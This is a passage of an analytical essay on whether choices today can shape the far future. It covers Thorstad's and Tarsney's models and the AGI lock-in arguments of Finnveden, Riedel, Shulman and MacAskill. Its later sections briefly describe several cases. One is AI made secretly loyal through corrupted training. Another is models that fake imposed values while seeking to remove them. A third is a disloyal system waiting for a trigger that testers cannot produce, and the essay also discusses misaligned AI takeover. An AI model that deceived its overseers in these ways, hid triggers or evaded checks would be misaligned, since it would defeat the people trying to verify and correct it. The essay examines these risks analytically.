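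His evidence against it comes mainly from persistence studies, such as those of wartime bombing. He also discounts the exceptions, partly because most of the events had immediate effects about as important as their lasting ones. For example, the African slave trade killed or enslaved millions, so it was clearly terrible regardless of its effect on trust today.

The figures for bombed cities cover only population, poverty and consumption. Thorstad grants that the atomic bombings also ended a major war, whose consequences would not appear in a comparison of Japanese cities. The data are also often too weak to rule out a lasting effect, as Conley and Kelly acknowledge.

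A bigger difficulty is that someone choosing what to do needs only one option with a large long-run effect, however rare such options are. Thorstad answers that people choose among the options they know about. There may be a group of seventeen children whose sight, if saved on the right days, would improve the whole course of history, but a donor with $5,000 for preventing blindness is choosing among half a dozen charities.

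He does allow for possible exceptions. In the 1990s the United States Congress began funding a search for dangerous asteroids, which has mapped about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across at a cost of $70 million. Preventing human extinction could make a lasting difference because extinction is permanent, and astronomers can predict orbits much better than anyone can predict politics.

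The case may also depend on who is acting. Thorstad points out that even a rich philanthropist would struggle to change the direction of the AI industry. A legislature has more power over it, and Schmidt and Barrett (2023) argue in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. If so, Thorstad's argument is weaker for governments than for donors. But governments wrote most of the constitutions in the table, and their greater power did not make those constitutions last.

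### Tarsney's model of events that cancel an effect

Tarsney asks how long an effect must last before it is worth more than something useful done now. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is on public health in poor countries, which he estimates would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is on reducing the risk of human extinction. He counts the benefits of the second only from 1,000 years in the future, using the formula

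EV = p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ × n(t)] × exp(−rt) dt.

In this formula, p is how much the spending changes the probability that civilisation still exists in 1,000 years, vₑ is the value of a year of civilisation on Earth, and vₛ is the value of a year at each settled star. The number of stars settled by time t is n(t), which grows roughly with the cube of time. The integral adds up the value of every year from the thousandth until the universe can no longer support life. If people never leave the solar system, the term for the stars is zero and the integral ends when the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

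The key parameter is r, the yearly rate of events that cancel the difference the spending made, such as a later catastrophe or the evolution of another intelligent species that replaces an extinct humanity. The factor exp(−rt) is the chance that no such event has happened by time t, so r is a constant hazard rate.

Tarsney deliberately uses a pessimistic value for p. He assumes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next 1,000 years by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for that whole time, and he gives $1 million its proportionate share of that increase. This makes p 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The long-term option is then better if r is below 0.000135 a year, or one cancelling event every 7,400 years on average. Without space settlement, r has to be below 0.000000012 a year, or one event in about 83 million years.

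A mean life of 200 years corresponds to an r of 0.005, which is far too high to pass either test. But the results are very sensitive to the assumptions. If people settle other stars, cutting r to a tenth can multiply the value of the long-term option by up to 10,000. Even if nobody leaves the solar system, the option can be better at a rate typical of ancient empires. This is true for any r below 0.006 if p is 10⁻¹⁰ and future civilisation is worth a hundred times as much each year as today's.

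In a 2022 critique, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object that the model starts after 1,000 years and so assumes that the effect has already survived that long. This is a serious problem for anyone applying historical rates. With the more generous values and an r of 0.005, the long-term option is worth 1.2 times the public health programme. If the same rate applied during the first 1,000 years, only 0.7 per cent of the effect would be left when the model starts, and the option would be worth less than a hundredth of the programme. In principle p could include this loss, but Tarsney bases p on a share of the world's labour, not on any record of how long effects last.

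Friedman and colleagues also point out that an effect can fade without any cancelling event. If a campaigner teaches one generation of leaders how to avoid nuclear war, the lesson may disappear as those leaders retire. Tarsney's r does not obviously account for this kind of forgetting, which was common among the cases in the table.

The long-term option looks much better when Tarsney allows for uncertainty. He thinks we should assign a probability of at least one in a thousand to space settlement and, if it happens, at least one in a thousand to an r of one in a million or less. Those two chances alone give the option about 47 times the expected value of the public health programme. This is the mixture calculation again, with smaller probabilities and a much larger possible benefit.

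Tarsney is uneasy about the result, because on some reasonable views most of the expected value could depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Friedman and colleagues add that he counts extremely good futures but excludes equally extreme bad ones by assumption, though they doubt that correcting this would change his conclusion.

He also expects r to be higher for reforms of institutions and values than for preventing extinction, since such reforms are easier to undo and easier for someone else to achieve later. The evidence from narrow votes supports him. If a vote's effect kept halving every 50 years, about a millionth of it would remain after 1,000 years. The erosion seems to slow down, so the true share is probably higher, but nobody has measured it beyond the first century.

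### Contingency and direction

An institution that lasts 1,000 years may still have no expected net benefit, because someone else might have created it anyway or because it might be as likely to do harm as good. Suppose a reform has the mixture's 1.7 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, and there is an even chance that nobody else would have introduced it by then. Suppose also that, if it lasts, it is 60 per cent likely to do good and 40 per cent likely to do an equal amount of harm. The net chance of a benefit is then 0.017 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.17 per cent, which is a tenth of the chance that the reform lasts.

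Direction is hard to predict partly because value depends on many things. Thorstad notes that we can often predict how many malaria deaths a supply of bed nets will prevent, but the nets also affect population size, economic growth and the social services that governments provide. Over centuries, these side effects have more time to accumulate. The medieval bishops who banned cousin marriage could predict that fewer cousins would marry, but they had no way to predict the ban's effect on trust between strangers, if there was one, or to judge whether it would be good.

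Efforts to influence AI have the same problem. Supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations, put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful. Thorstad suggests the money may instead have helped fund a company that will build dangerous systems.

Tarsney also raises the possibility that a civilisation lasts while its values drift between good and bad. Saving it would then have a permanent effect with an expected value near zero. He doubts this, because the good and bad periods would have to balance almost exactly. For a single institution, though, even a rough balance can remove most of the expected benefit, as the 60–40 example shows.

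Among the deliberate changes in the table, the narrow votes have the best evidence of contingency, but that evidence covers only 100 years and shows whether a policy was in force, not whether it did any good. Abolition is the change most clearly for the better. The campaigners of 1787 could be confident that fewer people in slavery would be better, and they would have been right about every year since, but we don't know for how many of those years fewer people were enslaved because of their campaign.

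## Whether AI could make choices last for millennia

Every institution in the historical record has depended on people, who die, disagree and change their minds. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI could end this dependence, and that AI systems could then run an institution that pursued almost any set of values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Setting up such an institution, like human extinction, would be a case of lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely.

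### Storing values, pursuing them and defending them

Founders can leave written rules, but their successors can't ask them how those rules apply to new cases. Nobody can ask Luke, for example, whether the rule about lending in his gospel covers a mortgage. With AGI, founders could store a whole mind, either a simulation of a human brain or an AI system that had spent years discussing hard cases with them. Whenever a new problem arose, their successors could start a fresh copy and ask it for a ruling. This might preserve much more of the founders' judgement than a text could. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that value systems are very complex and mostly implicit, but that language models have learned people's implicit values from their writing.

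Keeping the data intact is the easiest part. Suppose each copy of a digit has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption in a year. An institution that keeps three copies and trusts the majority has a 0.03 per cent chance of getting the digit wrong that year, and one that keeps nine has about a one in 80 million chance. If the copies are in different parts of the world, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

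Storing values is easier than ensuring that AI systems keep pursuing them. Nobody has yet solved the alignment problem, which is how to make an advanced AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a long-lived institution would need to solve only an easier version, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough and an institution that could ban rival systems could use slow and expensive methods.

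Loyal AI systems would still have to learn about the world, and learning might change their values, as it does in people. To guard against this, the institution could often reset them to a tested state, have less experienced copies supervise them, and put important decisions to a vote among fresh copies of the original mind. Voting would correct random errors, but an argument that persuaded one copy to abandon the founders' values would probably persuade the others too. The institution could keep its AI systems from seeing any such argument it found. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophy and new technology.

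The last part of the argument assumes that the institution already dominates the world militarily and economically. It could then build loyal AI systems in far greater numbers than people, and watch anyone who might create a rival. Natural disasters would be a minor threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century that one would end civilisation or ruin it permanently. At that rate, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years, and AI systems that needed no crops or sunlight should do better.

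### What is possible and what is likely

Finnveden and colleagues mostly discuss what would be feasible, and only briefly whether anyone would do it. They consider the arguments about storage and dominance solid. They are somewhat less sure that AI systems would stay loyal, because they can't rule out every source of drift. Still, they know of no credible objection to total stability. They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, which it could do by giving up growth and new technology. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they treat 20 per cent as a fairly safe minimum for that probability.

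Finnveden and colleagues also give a general reason to expect lock-in eventually. If permanent states exist and society has the same nonzero chance of entering one every year, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is 63 per cent within 1,000 years and almost 100 per cent within 10,000. The annual chance might instead fall towards zero if people learned to prevent lock-in, but they reply that permanently preventing it would also be a kind of stability. A more serious limitation is that the argument applies as much to the year 2900 as to this decade, so it doesn't show that choices made now are especially important.

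### MacAskill's mechanisms

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill accepts their argument and imagines how a dominant power might act on it. The power trains an AI system to enforce a constitution and gives it authority over military and police robots. The power also periodically reloads the original system to check that later systems still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it.

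He describes several other mechanisms. Rulers might stop ageing or copy their own minds. With this technology, Stalin could have filled the Politburo with copies of himself. People might choose the values of the AI systems they create, and later those of their children. They might also edit their own beliefs, for example to make their faith immune to evidence. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, the first settlers could keep them indefinitely. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that AI could also enforce treaties that stay binding even after both sides regret them.

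Some of these mechanisms don't require a dictator. A free society that designed its descendants might lock in its current morality without meaning to. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar danger, in which AI systems that allocate resources keep applying the values people held when they set the systems' goals, even after moral understanding has advanced. The effects would be lasting but unintended, like those of Peru's mita.

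MacAskill thinks rulers could also make their rule permanent in stages, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40.

Whether it works depends on how much safer each stage is than the last. Suppose a government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage, and each stage is twice as long as the one before. It has a 48 per cent chance of completing the seven stages that take it past 1,000 years, and a 17 per cent chance of completing the seventeen that take it past a million. If the chance of failure instead starts at 10 per cent and halves at every stage, the government has an 81 per cent chance of never failing.

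### Whether the remedies would work

A world government would face no foreign armies, but it could still break up in a war between its own provinces. In the computer simulation of Old World states, the largest empires all collapsed from within. Finnveden and colleagues point out that world government has been technically possible for only a short time, so the fact that nobody has created one is weak evidence about the future.

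Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, used data on past political leaders to model what would happen if they did not age. He estimated that authoritarian rulers would stay in power for only four more years on average, on top of about twelve. He gave the estimate in a podcast interview by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. When Finnveden and colleagues cited it in 2023, he had still not published the full results.

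Sandberg's explanation is that rivals remove most dictators before age does. A new dictator faces a high risk of losing power. The risk falls as he gets rid of competitors, then slowly rises, partly because of ageing. The fall resembles the early stages of MacAskill's escape velocity, but it doesn't continue. If ageless dictators ruled for 16 years on average and their risk of losing power stayed constant, only about one in 500 would last a century.

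The economist Bryan Caplan had told the same podcast that an immortal Stalin would have had an 80 per cent chance of still ruling Russia in 2018. This implies that his risk of losing power would have been about 0.3 per cent a year after 1953, when he died, compared with about 6 per cent for the average ruler in Sandberg's model. Both figures could be right, since Stalin had killed most of his rivals and was much more secure than an average dictator. Sandberg's data also can't show whether a few rulers would have lasted for millennia, because all the rulers in it aged. If one in fifty lasted 1,000 years, the average would rise by about 20 years instead of four.

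A regime can also survive its ruler. *When Dictators Die*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, finds that a dictator's death in office does not usually lead to regime change. The average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, according to Nyrup in *The Case Against Eternal Life*.

Generational turnover probably matters more for values than for regimes. Religion in Britain declined by about half with each generation, which could not have happened in the same way if nobody had died or if parents had been able to choose their children's beliefs. But people also change their minds during their lives. Most of the Chinese mothers who stopped binding their daughters' feet had bound feet themselves.

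New technology would be harder to guard against. It has disrupted values and institutions before: farming favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. MacAskill expects such disruption to end once people have invented everything important, but AGI would first bring a period of very rapid invention. Finnveden and colleagues note that AI could also speed up wars and shifts of power. If these events came a hundred times as fast and each was as dangerous as before, an institution with a mean life of 200 years would last two years on average. An institution could reduce the danger by halting research, but it would then be stuck with its existing weaknesses. Finnveden and colleagues are especially uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single attack might do worldwide damage if power were centralised.

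The proposed way to prevent revolt is to replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems and to watch everyone else. In 2022, renting eight chips that together had roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Using that much computing power to watch each person on Earth would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's total output. But Finnveden and colleagues cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen at least sixfold per decade. If that continued for 20 years, the cost would fall to about $20 trillion a year. An institution could probably also manage with much less surveillance.

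Loyal AI soldiers would replace the kind of insiders who have overthrown most dictators, but they would also make a new kind of coup possible. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by a researcher who started an organisation to study lock-in, describes how someone with access to an AI system's training could make it secretly loyal to them. A single corrupted training run could turn a whole army of AI soldiers at once, whereas human officers have to be persuaded one by one.

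An institution that escapes one cause of failure is still exposed to the others. If an institution lasts 200 years on average, cutting its annual risk of failure by 90 per cent would give it a 61 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, but only a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting 10,000. An even chance of lasting a million years would require cutting the risk by about 99.99 per cent, including the risk from causes nobody had thought of.

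### What past failures are evidence of

Nobody has yet built a permanent institution, but Finnveden and colleagues would not expect anyone to have done so without AGI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AGI would make lasting control feasible. If earlier institutions were equally likely to fail whether or not AGI would do so, their failures are no reason to change that estimate. History cannot support the claim either, so it depends almost entirely on arguments about technology.

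History is more useful for judging whether people would try to make their choices permanent. Many have tried, including the founders of chantries and waqfs. MacAskill also lists rulers, from Mary I of England to Pol Pot, who tried to wipe out competing beliefs. But constitutions usually include a way to amend them. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill argued against trying to fix today's best guesses forever, because they may contain errors that nobody can see yet.

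Founders have also been bad at predicting what would make their projects fail. Mani wrote his own scriptures to keep his religion from decaying, but it still died out. Franklin did not foresee the decline of apprenticeship, which hurt his loan scheme. Finnveden and colleagues say that their list of past causes is not meant to be exhaustive. AI advisers might predict failures better than Mani or Franklin could, but they would have to do so in a world changing much faster.

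Rivals have usually interfered with such plans. Akhenaten's successors demolished his temples, Napoleon brought back slavery, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because of its competitors. This record is strong evidence about how hard it would be to gain worldwide control, because the struggle to gain it would begin before anyone had a loyal AI army, but it is much weaker evidence about how long someone could keep that control.

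### Objections and replies

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality produces neither stable values nor world domination. Firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, but their values often change greatly. Software also decays, even though it doesn't age. Hanson finds it easy to imagine many immortal beings competing, too. The only route to permanent rule he finds in MacAskill's book is a single AI system rapidly becoming more capable than all of humanity, which he considers unlikely.

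Finnveden and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the point about values. Besides immortality, their argument relies on an institution being able to restart its founders from a backup to check whether it still follows their wishes, which a firm can't do. The point about competition is harder to answer. MacAskill replies that AI progress could accelerate so sharply that a small lead would become decisive, or that defence could become so strong that rivals would leave one another alone. He admits that past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, were temporary.

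A reader of MacAskill's essay summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, asked what would happen if several AI institutions had conflicting values. They might compete as species do, and natural selection would continue to shape their values. MacAskill's essay suggests that rival countries could agree to build AI systems that enforce a treaty between them. Each side would have to verify that the other's systems were loyal to the treaty. Work on current models hasn't shown that this is possible. *Here Are The Pathways* cites experiments in which researchers gave language models hidden objectives that are hard to detect in normal use.

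AI could speed up cultural change instead of stopping it. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should have, argues that a country's values and institutions stabilize each other and that AI could strengthen or unsettle the values. A constitution enforced by AI could survive only by force if people stopped believing in it. MacAskill expects a more stable arrangement, in which rulers create a population that agrees with them. That would work for new beings but would not change the minds of people already alive.

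Imperfect alignment could defeat an attempt to use AI to make choices last. *Against Coercion* (2026) predicts that advanced AI systems would pretend to hold values that people had forced on them, while looking for ways to remove those values. Finnveden and colleagues propose testing copies of the AI systems in simulated crises and inspecting their internal workings. But they accept that a disloyal system might wait to act until it received a signal that testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. Supervisors could watch for such signals, provided they were loyal themselves.

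If alignment fails, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to take over, rather than a return to ordinary human politics. This supports their claim that AGI could fix the course of the future, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a particular set of values to last. The developers would have permanently changed the future through carelessness, without any influence from the constitution they had written for their AI.

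Those in control might also change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues concede that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals they could never alter. Society could still become permanent gradually, if people made it more stable over centuries while growing surer of their values. They could also prevent all changes except those made by democratic vote. AI might then protect the voting procedure for a million years while the laws changed beyond recognition.

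Hanson also warns that a central authority strong enough to prevent lock-in could itself cause it. MacAskill accepts part of this in his 2022 book, where he says that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

### Multiplying the chances

Several things have to happen for a choice made today to shape the next thousand years in this way. The table gives a low and a high value for each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

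| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives this century | 50% | 90% |
| Control lasting 1,000 years is feasible | 20% | 90% |
| Someone achieves it | 2% | 50% |
| A particular choice made today predictably changes its content | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| All four | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 250 |

The high value for AGI is a forecast from the prediction website Metaculus that MacAskill cites. The low value for feasibility is the minimum that Finnveden and colleagues suggest for a trillion years, so it is very cautious for a thousand years. The other values are illustrative. MacAskill estimates how much of the future's variance will disappear this century, but not how much any one choice would affect the result.

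A 1 in 250 chance is an ordinary risk, the size people buy insurance against. If the chance is 1 in 50 million, the choice matters only to someone willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous effects, a kind of reasoning that makes Tarsney uneasy. The product also leaves out effects that are lasting but unpredictable. If AI systems one day enforce liberal values that come from the American constitution, its drafters will have shaped the far future in a way they could not have predicted in 1787.

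Most of the difference between the two results comes from the last step, the effect of a particular choice. Moving from the low to the high value for that step multiplies the product by 1,000, compared with 1.8 for AGI, 4.5 for feasibility and 25 for achievement. Someone could therefore accept nearly everything Finnveden and colleagues say and still have almost no influence over what lasts. The low value for the last step might suit a small donor, while the high one might suit the people who decide what goals a leading developer gives its AI.

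Even for those people, 1 per cent may be optimistic. If governments and companies kept weakening AI rules and pledges as fast as they weakened the first ones, only about one in forty would last ten years intact. If lock-in came ten years from now and only intact rules could affect it, two in five of the surviving rules would have to change the outcome for the chance to reach 1 per cent. A choice could also matter without lasting as a rule, for example by deciding which country or company develops AGI first, but then the people making the choice would have to predict what the winner would do with AGI.
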